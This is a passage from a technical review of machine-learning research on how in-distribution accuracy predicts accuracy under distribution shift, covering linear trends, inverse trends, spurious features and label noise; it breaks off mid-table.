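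This shows that models fail in similar ways, but Mania and Sra's condition depends on which questions models get wrong and not on which wrong answer they choose. A measure used by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, comes closer. They build on a score that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

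(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For the 70% and 80% models in the table, the expected share is 62%. Independent errors give a score of 0 and nested errors give (0.90 − 0.62)/0.38 = 0.74. For two models with fixed accuracies, a higher score always means a lower dominance probability. Goel and colleagues' version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence, so it doesn't correspond exactly to dominance probability. They found that their score rises as language models become more capable, as one would expect if errors were becoming more nested.

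Nesting was far from perfect in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a legal benchmark that tested 15 models. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best model was therefore wrong and some weaker model right on 7.9% of the questions, or about five sixths of those the best model missed. No single model's dominance probability against the best one can exceed 7.9%, but this is weak evidence of nesting, because the best model missed only 9.5% of the questions and the probability could not have been higher than that. These studies also leave the second condition untested, since none compared the same patterns of errors before and after a shift.

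### Regression with random features

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, took a different approach and calculated the exact error of models that resemble a neural network with one hidden layer. The hidden layer's weights are random, and training adjusts only the output layer. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is a linear function of them plus noise, and the shift changes the covariance of the inputs but not the target function. The results hold in the limit where the numbers of training examples, input dimensions and random features all grow in proportion.

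Let r be the number of random features per training example. When r is above 1 and training uses no penalty on large weights, the formula for the squared error simplifies to:

error = a + b/(r − 1)

The constants a and b depend on the test source but not on r, so enlarging the model shrinks the same term, 1/(r − 1), in both the ID and the OOD error. OOD error is therefore an exact linear function of ID error, whose slope is the OOD value of b divided by the ID value.

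Tripuraneni and colleagues also relate the slope to how hard the shift is. They call a shift hard if the new inputs vary relatively more in directions where the training inputs varied little, since the model has learned less about them. In their theory, if the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. They compared this with published ImageNet results. Accuracy on greyscale images rose by more than a point for each point of ImageNet accuracy, while accuracy on the remake with the most frequently picked images rose by less than a point. The comparison is only qualitative, because the theory is about squared error and the ImageNet results are accuracies.

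The exact line holds only for models that differ in size. The relation curves sharply when models have fewer features than training examples, and slightly when training penalizes large weights.

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, extended this kind of analysis to classification. They considered linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, trained with a squared penalty on the weights. In the high-dimensional limit, all of these classifiers fall on one curve, whatever the loss function, the number of training examples or the amount of label noise. If the new data vary only in directions that the training data also covered, the curve is:

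log tan(π × OOD error) = log tan(π × ID error) + ½ log h

Here h is above 1 when the new data emphasise features that the classifier learned poorly. With h = 4, an ID accuracy of 80% corresponds to 69.2% on the new data, and 95% corresponds to 90.2%. LeJeune and colleagues point out that this transformation is very similar to the probit, but the close match is with the probit of twice the error rate. On the ordinary probit scale, the curve for h = 4 has a slope of about 0.6 between ID accuracies of 60% and 80%, and about 1.1 between 95% and 99%. The theory therefore explains why classifiers fall on the same curve better than it explains why that curve is so straight.

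The result also depends on using accuracy as the metric. Developers often monitor the logistic loss during training, but under the same assumptions, ID and OOD values of this loss don't fall on a single curve. One model could therefore have a lower ID loss than another but a higher OOD loss, even where higher ID accuracy always goes with higher OOD accuracy.

### Why unlike architectures share a line

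| Theory | Main assumptions | Prediction | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Linear classifiers, many dimensions, a shift unrelated to the classifier | Probit line with slope α/γ | Intercepts, nonlinear classifiers |
| Mania and Sra | Nearly nested errors, limited change in joint errors | Rough line in raw percentages | Why errors are nested, why the probit fits so well |
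| Tripuraneni and colleagues | Random-feature models larger than the training set | Exact line in squared error as size varies | Accuracy, other kinds of model |
| LeJeune and colleagues | Linear classifiers that share the same features | One curve for many losses and sample sizes | Models that learn different features |

Under each theory's assumptions, models that perform better in distribution also perform better out of distribution, so an inverse trend requires an additional factor, such as a spurious feature.

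The hardest observation to explain is that nearest neighbours, random forests and deep networks fell on the same CIFAR-10 line. The calculations for random features and linear classifiers hold the type of features fixed, so they explain only why variants of one design should fall on a line. LeJeune and colleagues' theory predicts a different curve for each set of features. When they trained several networks to tell odd from even digits and tested them on a harder collection of handwriting, each design followed its own curve, so even neural networks don't always share a line. The theory fitted all but one of these curves well.

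The Gaussian theorem covers only linear classifiers. Their weights can differ greatly, because none of them can have learned anything about a random shift. Nearest neighbours and random forests also followed the theorem's line, but that result came from simulated data. In real images, a new camera or search procedure may change the data in a direction related to what models learn.

Mania and Sra's account applies to any architecture, because a model's design matters only by affecting which images it gets right. If roughly the same images are easy for nearest neighbours and deep networks, the two can share a line without sharing any internal features. The 66 ImageNet models included two that used Fisher vectors, an older method that is not a neural network, so there is a little evidence of nesting across very different designs. Mania and Sra leave open whether the similarity between models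 comes from the training data, the types of model or something else. They guess that CLIP is off the line because its errors are unlike those of earlier models, but they did not test this.

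## Experiments that found scatter, curves and inverse trends

All of these theories make assumptions that real data can violate, and on some datasets the trend is weak, curved or absent. The clearest case is Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset in WILDS, where models with 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Models train on 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals, and the OOD test uses 85,054 patches from ten slides at another hospital, where staff stain and photograph the tissue differently. Miller and colleagues trained 461 models on Camelyon17.

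### Scatter across hospitals

Miller and colleagues looked for the source of this scatter by changing how they trained the models. They also trained each model with ten random seeds and averaged its accuracies, to see whether random variation between training runs was responsible.

| Models | R² for single runs | R² after averaging ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Trained from scratch, stopped at the best ID validation accuracy | not reported | 0.77 |
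| Trained from scratch, stopped at the best OOD validation accuracy | not reported | 0.46 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Trained on images with randomly altered colours | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging made almost no difference to the models trained from scratch, so chance does not explain their scatter. Pretraining on ImageNet made the fit worse. Altering the colours to mimic the differences between hospitals improved the fit most, and also raised average OOD accuracy considerably. This suggests that much of the scatter comes from how models respond to unfamiliar staining. But all the models trained this way had fairly high ID accuracy, so the R² of 0.95 might not hold for weaker ones. Miller and colleagues do not explain why stopping training early on ID data also tightened the trend.

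Another possible cause is that test patches from one slide share the same piece of tissue and the same stain, so a model that handles the stain badly may misclassify thousands of them together. The 85,054 patches come from ten slides, so they are much less informative than the same number of independent images would be.

Miller and colleagues simulated this problem with airplanes and cats from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. They picked a few images per category and made altered copies until each test set had 10,000 images. The line fitted very poorly with one or two originals per category. It fitted much better with 100 or 500, and R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set mattered less, since two originals per category still gave an R² of 0.89. The simulation shows that near-duplicates can cause scatter, but nobody has measured how much of the scatter on Camelyon17 they cause.

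Near-duplicates can also spoil the ID test. Wildlife cameras take photographs in bursts, and the first version of the WILDS wildlife dataset split these photographs at random between the training set and the ID test set, so many ID test images had close matches in the training set. Fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores but widely varying OOD scores, which produced a nearly vertical line. The later version splits the photographs by date, and there the fine-tuned models follow a much clearer trend. Some training settings also differed between the two experiments, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause. The way researchers measure ID accuracy can therefore make a trend disappear, even if the new data are equally unfamiliar.

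### Four patterns in 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested a much wider range of shifts than Camelyon17 covers. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 models, using nine network architectures pretrained on ImageNet. Their 36 datasets covered ten tasks and gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD data. The models also differed in data augmentation and in whether fine-tuning changed the whole network or only its last layer. Some models trained on all the available images, and others on only 100 or 10 per category.

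The plots showed four patterns:

| Pattern | Example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Clip art and sketches | Improvements on the old data carry over to the new data |
| Vertical line | Sketches and photographs | Models reach the same ID accuracy using different features, and only some of these features work on the new data |
| Horizontal line near zero | Infographics and quick drawings | Almost nothing the models learned carries over |
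| No clear trend | Wildlife cameras at two locations | ID accuracy is almost no guide to OOD accuracy |

Researchers attribute the vertical line to underspecification, meaning that the training data do not specify which of several equally accurate solutions a model should learn. Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of models by OOD accuracy seemed largely random from one dataset pair to the next. They therefore reject the simpler explanation that the ID test is too easy to separate good models from bad ones, because the same models should then have had the best OOD accuracy on every dataset.

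ID accuracy was still the best predictor of OOD accuracy among the measures that use only ID data. Averaged over the tasks, the architecture with the lowest ID error (10.1%) also had the lowest OOD error (36.4%), and the one with the highest ID error (14.5%) had the highest OOD error (44.3%). Results on many individual pairs can still scatter despite this average trend. Accuracy on other OOD datasets for the same task was an even better predictor, so a developer with labelled data from a second hospital should use it when choosing a model for a third.

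For the original ImageNet models, accuracy on ImageNet was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy on its shifted test sets, but this pattern did not carry over to the other tasks. Much of the early evidence for the line came from remakes and variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where results may follow the line more closely than usual.

However, Wenzel and colleagues report that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness", and conclude that raising ID accuracy is still a good strategy. They accept that trade-offs may exist, but suspect that they are uncommon in test sets not designed to be adversarial.

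### Inverse trends during training

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found the missing inverse correlation on Camelyon17, a dataset that Wenzel and colleagues had also used. They took ten networks that the creators of WILDS had trained from different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). This gave 1,000 classifiers with standard training.

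They also wanted classifiers that standard training would rarely produce. To get them, they trained 24 last layers at once on the same fixed features, with a penalty for being alike:

total loss = classification loss + 10 × similarity

The similarity term compares the classifiers' gradients, which measure how strongly each feature affects a classifier's preferred answer. For each training image, it multiplies the gradients of every pair of classifiers, feature by feature, and adds up the results. The sum is large when two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way. Training keeps the sum small, which pushes the classifiers to rely on different features. The researchers chose 24 classifiers and a weight of 10 because this gave a wide range of ID accuracies. Repeating the procedure produced 24,000 deliberately diverse classifiers.

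With standard training, more epochs tended to raise ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The range of ID accuracies was narrow, and for some networks the downward trend was visible only on enlarged plots. The trend was much clearer among the diverse classifiers, whose OOD accuracy first rose and then fell as ID accuracy increased. The most accurate classifiers at the old hospitals were therefore not the most accurate at the new one.

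Earlier plots could easily have hidden this falling trend. The ten original networks differed considerably in OOD accuracy, which ranged from about 65% to 90% for one network and from about 45% to 70% for another. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, using only the classifiers with standard training for ten epochs, the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Fixing the number of epochs had removed the variation that produced the falling trend, and the differences between networks hid what remained.

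Wenzel and colleagues varied the number of epochs, but they used only four combinations of epochs and learning rate, chosen to include the best-performing models. The trend had been revealed by comparing early and late stages of one training run, and their plots contain few such comparisons.

Training length does not have this effect on every dataset. In the 2021 survey, ResNets stayed on the CIFAR-10 line through all 350 epochs. On Camelyon17, longer training may make a classifier rely more on features specific to the first three hospitals. Teney and colleagues also show, in a simple linear model, that adding a spurious feature can improve ID results but worsen OOD results.

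### Whether practitioners would meet such models

A hospital would have little reason to train 24 classifiers to be as different as possible. The diverse classifiers show that a trade-off is possible with these features, but their number doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces one. The Camelyon17 experiments were also simplified in that only the classifiers' last layer varied. Teney and colleagues did not apply the diversity method to whole networks, which would have required much more computation.

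The 1,000 classifiers with standard training are more realistic. Developers have to decide when to stop training, and they commonly keep the version with the highest ID validation accuracy. Where the trend is inverse, this leads them to discard the versions that would do best on new data.

Teney and colleagues tested five other datasets, which they chose without knowing what patterns to expect. They used standard architectures and established training methods, without the diversity penalty, and plotted the results after every epoch.

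| Data | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of research papers | Assign one of 172 subject categories in a different period | Clear inverse trend |
| Waterbirds | Classify birds when the usual link between bird and background is reversed | Inverse trend |
| Online comments | Detect toxic comments about different groups | Trade-off after fine-tuning the whole network, minimal when training only the last layer |
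| Yearbook portraits | Classify portraits from a different period as male or female | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the best models |
| Hospital records | Predict readmission in a different period | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count the first four as inverse trends of varying extent, which is generous because the portraits mostly show a rising trend. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset made by combining birds with backgrounds. For the birds and the comments, the OOD score is accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Some of the training methods give small groups more weight to raise accuracy in them, which can lower average ID accuracy, so part of the trade-off between methods is deliberate. The abstracts are stronger evidence because they are real data from different periods, and the trade-off appeared even between epochs of the same training run.

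These results show that inverse trends also occur outside worst-case constructions, but they don't establish how common such trends are, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is avoidable, since methods that build in knowledge of the task have beaten both the best ID accuracy and the best OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments. The trade-off applies to a particular kind of model trained in a particular way, and a developer may be able to avoid it by changing the model or the training.

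### A curve between subpopulations

A relation can also be very regular without being a line. *Accuracy on the Curve* examined shifts in which the old and new data contain the same subpopulations in different proportions. For example, most of the cats in a training set might be indoors and most of the dogs outdoors, with a minority of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In the main experiments, the majority made up 90% of the ID data and 50% of the OOD data, so that:

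ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

If minority accuracy were a linear function of majority accuracy, these formulas would put every model on a straight line in raw percentages. The researchers trained 500 models on each of six datasets and instead found an upward-bending curve, which they call a "moon shape". As majority accuracy improves, minority accuracy at first rises slowly or even falls, then climbs steeply. The made-up models below follow such a curve.

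| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 59.0% | 55.0% |
| B | 80% | 35% | 75.5% | 57.5% |
| C | 95% | 75% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| Random choice between A and C | 77.5% | 62.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

From A to B, ID accuracy rises by 16.5 points but OOD accuracy by only 2.5, because accuracy falls on the minority by most of what it gains on the majority. From B to C, ID accuracy rises by a similar amount, but OOD accuracy rises by 27.5 points. A straight line through A and C would put B's OOD accuracy at about 70%, more than 12 points too high.

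The last row shows why it is surprising that trained models stay close to the curve. Suppose a program tosses a coin for each image and uses model A for heads and model C for tails. Its accuracies lie halfway between theirs. Changing the odds of the coin could move the program to any point on the straight line between A and C, so a classifier can lie well above the curve.

Spurious features make the curve more pronounced. On the three datasets that contained them, the relation stayed curved after the probit transform, while on the three without them it became nearly linear. The researchers then tested the cause directly with birds, cars, horses and planes from CIFAR-10. The task was to separate things that fly from things that stay on land, and the spurious feature was whether the image showed a vehicle or an animal. Every training set had 10,000 images, split equally between the two classes,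 with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals. The researchers varied only how strongly the class was linked to the spurious feature, and the curve became more pronounced as that link grew stronger.

This is better evidence of a cause than a comparison between datasets, which differ in many ways. The curve also appeared in models trained from scratch and in models trained with three algorithms designed for distribution shift. It appeared even among models trained for the same number of epochs, so differences in training length are not needed to produce it.

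As ID accuracy increases, minority accuracy first falls and then recovers, the reverse of the pattern on Camelyon17, where OOD accuracy rose and then fell. A developer who sees OOD results worsen therefore cannot tell from that alone whether further gains in ID accuracy will improve them or make them worse.

### Tables of data

Many practical classifiers use tables, such as medical records and loan applications, rather than images or text. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The methods included neural networks, robustness algorithms and boosted decision trees, which are often the strongest choice for tables. A well-tuned decision-tree model lost as little as 1.25 points of accuracy when predicting income in a new region, and as much as 34.5 points when predicting whether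 pupils at new schools would answer the next question correctly.

Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81, which Gardner and colleagues describe as a linear trend. Unlike the trends in the image surveys, this one combines tasks. If unemployment is easier to predict than diabetes in both the old and the new data, that alone creates a correlation, even if ID accuracy doesn't help choose between models on either task. The researchers also tuned each method over 100 trials and kept the version with the highest ID validation accuracy. Each task therefore contributes at most 19 points, all from well-tuned models, which makes it hard to see the shape of a trend within a task.

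The four tasks furthest from the trend were those where the proportion of "yes" answers changed most. ID accuracy and the size of that change together accounted for more than 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. Because the change is the same for every model on a task, it helps explain why accuracy drops more on some tasks than on others, but not why one model does better than another on the same task.

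Models can change rank by accuracy when the proportions of groups in the data change, even if each model's accuracy within each group stays the same. This could happen if, for example, 80% of borrowers in the old data repaid their loans but only 50% in the new data did.

| Model | Accuracy for borrowers who repay | Accuracy for those who default | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
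| First | 90% | 60% | 84.0% | 75.0% |
| Second | 80% | 76% | 79.2% | 78.0% |

The first model is more accurate than the second on the old data and less accurate on the new data, although neither has become better or worse at recognizing either kind of borrower. In TableShift, algorithms designed for changes in proportions did not remove the accuracy drops, and often lowered both ID and OOD accuracy. The other robustness methods tended to shrink the drop by lowering ID accuracy without raising OOD accuracy. In the terms used for ImageNet models, they improved effective robustness but not relative robustness.

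Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Curation Matters*, found that a good linear fit can be misleading. They trained 934 model configurations to predict whether working adults in California earned more than $50,000, then tested them on four other US states and Puerto Rico. One set of models used the original table. For the others, the researchers turned each row into a sentence and used one of four language models to convert it into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers.

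Many models trained on embeddings gave everyone the same answer. Such a model's accuracy equals the share of people for whom that answer is correct, so all the models that give it fall on the same point. In one family of models tested on Puerto Rico, 61.6% of the configurations gave everyone the same answer. Their identical points raised R² well above its value for the models trained on the original table, though the remaining models showed no linear trend. The single-answer models, though useless, also appeared to be among the most accurate because most people in the Puerto Rico data earned less than the threshold.

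The F1 score penalizes models that ignore one class more than accuracy does, and using it reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even when models trained on the table showed a linear trend, the same configurations trained on embeddings did not always show one. A developer should therefore check what the models predict before relying on a high R².

### Changed inputs and changed labels

One proposed explanation for these differences is that data can shift in two ways. The mix of inputs can change, or the relation between inputs and labels can. That relation rarely changes in photographs, because a picture of a cat is labeled "cat" whichever camera took it. In tables, it can change whenever an important variable is missing. For example, two people with the same recorded age, education and occupation may have different chances of earning $50,000 if one lives in California and the other in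 Puerto Rico, because wages and prices differ. Mattioli and colleagues describe such changes as far more common in tables than in the image benchmarks that provide most of the evidence for the line. WhyShift, a 2023 study of tabular data by Liu and colleagues, also focused on separating the two kinds of shift.

The evidence does not support a simple rule that the line holds when the inputs change and fails when their relation to the labels changes. Adding independent noise to CIFAR-10 images changes only the inputs, but it left only a loose trend. The different staining at the new hospital in Camelyon17 is also mainly a change in the inputs. In TableShift, the size of the drop in accuracy was not clearly connected with either the measured change in inputs or the measured change in their relation to the labels. That result does not settle the matter, because it concerns the drop and not the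 scatter between models.

The distinction also depends on which features a model uses. Reversing the backgrounds in Waterbirds doesn't change any bird's species, so only the mix of images changes for a model that relies on the whole bird, while the relation to the label reverses for a model that relies on the background. The same test set can therefore amount to a different shift for each model, which is why their accuracies can move in opposite directions. The trend depends less on the formal type of shift than on whether the compared models rely on the same features and whether those features keep the same relation to the label.

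### The choice of models

The sample of models therefore affects the pattern as much as the data do. On Camelyon17, the same training data and the same new hospital produced a loose cloud, a fairly tight line, a vertical strip and a falling curve, depending on the colours in the training images, the length of training and whether the researchers combined different networks. Selecting models by ID accuracy can hide this variation. Teney and colleagues give the example of Spawrious, a 2023 image benchmark. Its creators tuned every method for ID accuracy, then reported no correlation between ID and OOD results. All the methods scored 98% to 99% ID, so the plot could hardly have shown a correlation.

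Some linear trends hold even when a different sample of models is plotted, as the CIFAR-10 experiments showed. To find out whether this is true for a new dataset, a developer has to plot the models under consideration, including versions from different stages of training, and mark which points come from the same network.

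## Spurious features and label noise as causes of failure

Researchers can investigate why the trend between ID and OOD accuracy weakens or reverses by adding a suspected cause to the data, such as a spurious feature or wrong labels, and seeing how the trend changes.

### A spurious feature in a linear model

Teney and colleagues use a linear model to explain the inverse trends they found. A simplified version has one stable feature, x, and one spurious feature, z, and the task is to predict a number, y:

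y = x + ε

z = y + aη

Here ε is the part of y that x doesn't explain, with variance σ². The term η is independent noise with variance 1, and a sets how noisy the spurious feature z is. In the new source, x is as informative as before, but the noise level in z changes from a to b.

The best linear predictor puts some weight w on z and the remaining 1 − w on x. Its error on one example is (1 − w)ε − waη. The two noise terms are independent, so the average squared errors are:

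ID error = (1 − w)²σ² + w²a²

OOD error = (1 − w)²σ² + w²b²

Standard training minimizes the ID error, which gives w = σ²/(σ² + a²). The OOD error is lowest at w = σ²/(σ² + b²), which is smaller if b is larger than a. In that case, any increase in w between these two weights lowers the ID error and raises the OOD error, so the two errors are inversely related across models in this range. The table uses made-up values of σ² = 1, a² = 0.25 and b² = 4.

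| Weight on the spurious feature | ID error | OOD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 (standard training) | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Both errors fall at first, then move in opposite directions, as they did for the diverse classifiers on Camelyon17.

The trade-off depends on the size of the shift. With standard training, using z raises the OOD error only if b² is greater than σ² + 2a², which is 1.5 in this example. Under a milder shift, using z lowers the OOD error too. Teney and colleagues prove more generally that, with any number of features, adding a spurious feature lowers the ID error, and that it raises the OOD error if the feature's noise changes enough between the sources.

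This shift changes a feature that helps lower the training error, so training itself makes the model more vulnerable to the shift. In the Gaussian model, the shift was unrelated to what the classifiers had learned.

### Noisy labels on digits and satellite images

Real training sets also contain label noise, meaning some labels are wrong. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) tested whether label noise could reverse a rising trend.

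The researchers first trained small networks to classify handwritten digits by whether they were below five. They coloured the digits so that colour gave some information about the label, and flipped a share of the training labels. They trained networks of different widths until each fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. At low levels of label noise, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, but at higher levels of noise, networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

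Sanyal and colleagues used satellite images in five categories for their second experiment. They selected the training images so that 90% followed a fixed pairing of world region and category, and they corrupted each training label with a probability of 0.5. The OOD test set was the ordinary WILDS set of later images, on which they had not imposed this pairing. They fine-tuned about 400 networks with different architectures, widths and settings.

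| Planted link between region and category | Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Yes | Noisy | Yes | Inverse |
| Yes | Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker |
| No | Noisy | Not reported | Almost none |

Neither the spurious link nor label noise reversed the trend on its own. However, label noise alone was enough to remove the trend, so a developer with noisy labels could be unable to predict OOD accuracy even if the data had no strong spurious feature.

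The evidence that memorizing wrong labels causes the reversal is weaker than the evidence about the noise itself. The networks that did not fit every label had stopped training early, had stronger penalties on large weights or were narrower. Any of these differences could also affect how a network uses the region. The experiment also used severe noise and does not establish how much a typical dataset would need for the trend to reverse.

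### How memorized errors cause new ones

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a theorem about linear classifiers. In their setting, a few signal features determine the label, and the rest, called nuisance features, are irrelevant to it. The shift adds a random amount to each nuisance feature and does not change the signal features. A classifier that used only signal features would therefore be just as accurate on the new data.

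The classifier's score is the weighted sum of the features, and its answer is the sign of the score. Suppose that it uses m nuisance features. The theorem has three conditions:

- Sensitivity: the weight on each of these features has a size between τ and M.
- Alignment: the average shift pushes against the weights, lowering the score by at least γ times the sum of their sizes.
- Small margins: no positive score is above C, which is less than τγm.

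The shift then lowers the score by at least τγm on average, which is more than enough to turn any positive answer negative. Each feature's shift also varies randomly around its average, with a spread of σ. The probability that a given positive answer flips is at least:

1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²))

For example, if τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 1, the probability is at least 12% with 25 nuisance features, 89% with 50 and 99.9% with 100. It rises quickly because the average push grows in proportion to m, while the random variation grows only with the square root of m.

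Label noise makes a classifier use more nuisance features. Signal features cannot reproduce a wrong label, so a classifier that fits every training label must use nuisance features to fit the wrong ones. At a fixed noise rate, the number of wrong labels grows with the training set. If 20% of labels are wrong, a training set of 300 examples has about 60 wrong labels, and one of 3,000 has about 600.

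This is why more data can make OOD accuracy worse. Sanyal and colleagues simulated data with one signal feature and 299 nuisance features, and flipped 20% of the training labels. As the training set grew, the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights. ID accuracy rose because the classifier also learned the signal feature better, but OOD accuracy fell. Without label noise, both accuracies rose. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that larger datasets do not remove the inverse trend and may strengthen it.

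The alignment condition is the hardest to justify. In the simulation, the researchers chose the shift after training and pushed each nuisance feature against the sign of its weight, which is close to an adversarial attack. They argue that some alignment is normal because a shift at an exact right angle to the weights is very unlikely. But when they varied the angle, the inverse trend appeared below 45 degrees and gave way to a positive one as the angle approached 90. In 299 dimensions, a shift unrelated to the classifier is usually within a few degrees of a right angle, so it would rarely produce the inverse trend.

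A spurious feature can provide the alignment without an adversary. In training, the classifier learns to put weight on the feature because it predicts the label, and the classifier then makes more mistakes when the correlation between the feature and the label changes. This may be why the satellite trend reversed only when the researchers added such a correlation to the data.

### When more data helps

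Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found that more data reduces the harm from label noise. They studied linear classifiers with more weights than training examples, which can fit any set of labels. Such a classifier can rely on the stable features and memorize the mislabelled examples. Or it can rely on the spurious features and memorize every example whose training label they get wrong. If there are n examples, the spurious features match the true label in a share g of them, and a share η of the labels are flipped, relying on the spurious features means memorizing this many more examples:

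n(1 − g)(1 − 2η)

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the spurious features match the true label in 95% of them. With clean labels, a classifier that relies on the stable features has nothing to memorize, while one that relies on the spurious features must memorize 50 examples. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the two classifiers must memorize 250 and 275 examples, so the difference shrinks from 50 to 25. Standard training tends towards solutions with small weights, and memorizing an example adds to the weights. Spurious features often need smaller weights than stable ones, so label noise can lead training to rely on them. More data counteracts this, because the difference grows with the number of examples.

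Qiao and Low confirmed both effects in a simulation. Noise raised the error much more on the minority of examples where the spurious link did not hold than on the majority, and more data reduced the error on both groups.

The two studies disagree about the effect of more data because they simulate different shifts. In Qiao and Low's simulation, the new data contain more examples that break the spurious link, but the features the classifier uses to memorize do not shift. In the simulation by Sanyal and colleagues, those are the features that shift. A developer with a noisy dataset therefore can't assume that collecting more of the same data will help or hurt.

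Label noise also lowers accuracy on real images. When Qiao and Low flipped 10% of the labels in Waterbirds, standard training's accuracy in the worst group fell from 86.7% to 61.4%. On a task of recognizing blond hair in celebrity photographs, it fell from 88.1% to 63.1%. Some algorithms discourage memorization. They beat standard training on noisy coloured digits but had no consistent advantage on the real datasets, perhaps because pretrained networks need so few training steps that they memorize little.

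The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped labels only in minority groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Labelling one of these waterbirds a landbird makes its label match its background, so each error strengthens the spurious link. An existing method for correcting noisy labels scored 88.1% in the worst group when 10% of the minority labels were flipped, but 7.5% when 60% were flipped. Jo and colleagues propose giving more weight to training examples that resemble a small set of correctly labelled minority examples. Their method scored 78.3% at the higher rate.

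### Inverse trends without added noise

On the satellite images, the spurious link reversed the trend only when the labels were noisy. But Teney and colleagues found inverse trends on several datasets without adding noise.

One possible reason is that the labels already contained errors. Jo and colleagues point out that Waterbirds includes mislabelled images and that the standard version of the coloured digits has 25% label noise by design. But neither team tested whether the existing errors in Waterbirds are enough to cause its inverse trend.

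The linear model suggests a broader explanation. Standard training gives the spurious feature a weight of σ²/(σ² + a²), which is zero if the stable feature determines y exactly. The spurious feature only helps predict the part of y that the stable feature does not explain. Wrong labels leave part of y unexplained, and so does missing information, which Qiao and Low treat as a form of label noise. For example, if a photograph is too blurred to identify the bird, the background still helps predict the label, even though the label is correct.

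The strength of the shift probably matters as well. In the Waterbirds test, the usual link between bird and background is reversed, while the satellite test set lacks the planted link. Relying on a reversed feature causes more errors than relying on one that has become uninformative. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports an extreme case, using clinical data with very strong planted spurious correlations. Models with standard training relied on these correlations so completely that they did worse than chance once the correlations flipped.

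Making a model rely less on the background can also raise its worst-group accuracy while lowering its average accuracy, even without added label noise. Jo and colleagues report that standard training on Waterbirds gave an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 62.6%. Their method lowered the average to 92.7% and raised the worst-group accuracy to 90.9%. Adding label noise can make such a trade-off worse.

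### Misleading cues in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and developers often choose between them by their scores on a general benchmark. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested whether such scores predict performance on questions designed to mislead. They asked 18 models whether particular objects were present in photographs. They ranked the models by their error on questions about random objects, and again by how often they hallucinated, meaning that they reported an object that the scene suggested but did not contain. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of −0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, so error on random objects barely predicted hallucination.

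A living room suggests a remote control, for example, whether or not there is one in the photograph. Mohammad and Younis call features such as the surrounding scene cues, and they predict a model's error on new data from how much it relies on them:

predicted error = source error + reliance × share of questions on which the cue misleads

Source error is the model's error on 200 labelled questions about familiar images, and it serves as the ID error. To measure reliance on the scene, the researchers digitally erased an object from each of 100 photographs but left the objects that usually accompany it. They asked the model whether the erased object was present and recorded the error rate. To remove any effect of the editing, they subtracted the error rate for an unrelated absent object in the same edited photographs. A separate detector estimated how often the cue was misleading in the new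 images. When there are several cues, such as the scene and any text in the image, the formula adds a term for each.

For a single cue, the formula follows from averaging. Let t be the share of questions on which the cue misleads. A model's overall error is (1 − t) times its error on ordinary questions plus t times its error on misleading ones. If these two error rates are the same in the new data as in the old, overall error changes linearly with t, and the slope is the extra error on misleading questions.

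In an invented example, model A's error is 0.10 + 0.31t and model B's is 0.15 + 0.04t. The slopes come from two real models that Mohammad and Younis compared, but the starting errors are made up.

| Share of misleading questions (t) | Error of model A | Error of model B |
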